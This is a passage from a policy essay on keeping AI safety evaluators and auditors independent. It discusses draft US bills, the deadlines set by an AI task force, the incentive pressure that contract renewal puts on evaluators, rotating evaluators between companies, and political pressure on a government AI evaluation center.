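In December the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. Each company has until December 31 to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor, but will face no penalty for missing that date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they have to settle the standards those auditors will apply.

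A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress would let developers pay independent evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. If they found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill, they would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it.

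That rule protects an evaluator's current fee but not its next contract. Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year from one developer, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing next year's contract from 10 to 40 percent. The report costs the evaluator an expected $3 million. A body like the one the Federation of American Scientists proposes could reduce this pressure by funding evaluators itself, especially if it also assigned them to companies. In Congress, an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, directed the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether auditors remained independent of the industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

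The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers could not threaten to end the evaluators' contracts, but they could still offer them much better-paid jobs. The bill would also let Commerce's AI evaluation center require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" in AI development, which might preserve some of the jobs where future reviewers learn to build.

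Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into force. The bill's sponsors were still asking experts for comments when they released an outline in November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). They could use that time to settle how long an evaluator may stay at one company and how long they must then wait before taking a job there. Because the government would oversee several developers, it could move evaluators between companies every two or three years. That would let evaluators compare safety practices, though each move would also introduce them to another possible employer.

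In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review can catch dangers that a check just before release would miss. OpenAI also uses safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. However, its leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. The protocols for OpenAI's outside assessors address later employment through "cool off periods."

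Government evaluators also need protection from political pressure. Officials at the Commerce Department's evaluation center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls the center "tiny" and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, with only about five leading developers, government tests could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry. The center may currently have too few people to run such tests. The conflict of interest would be greater in a single national project, because the government would both build the models and employ the people who decide whether they are safe.
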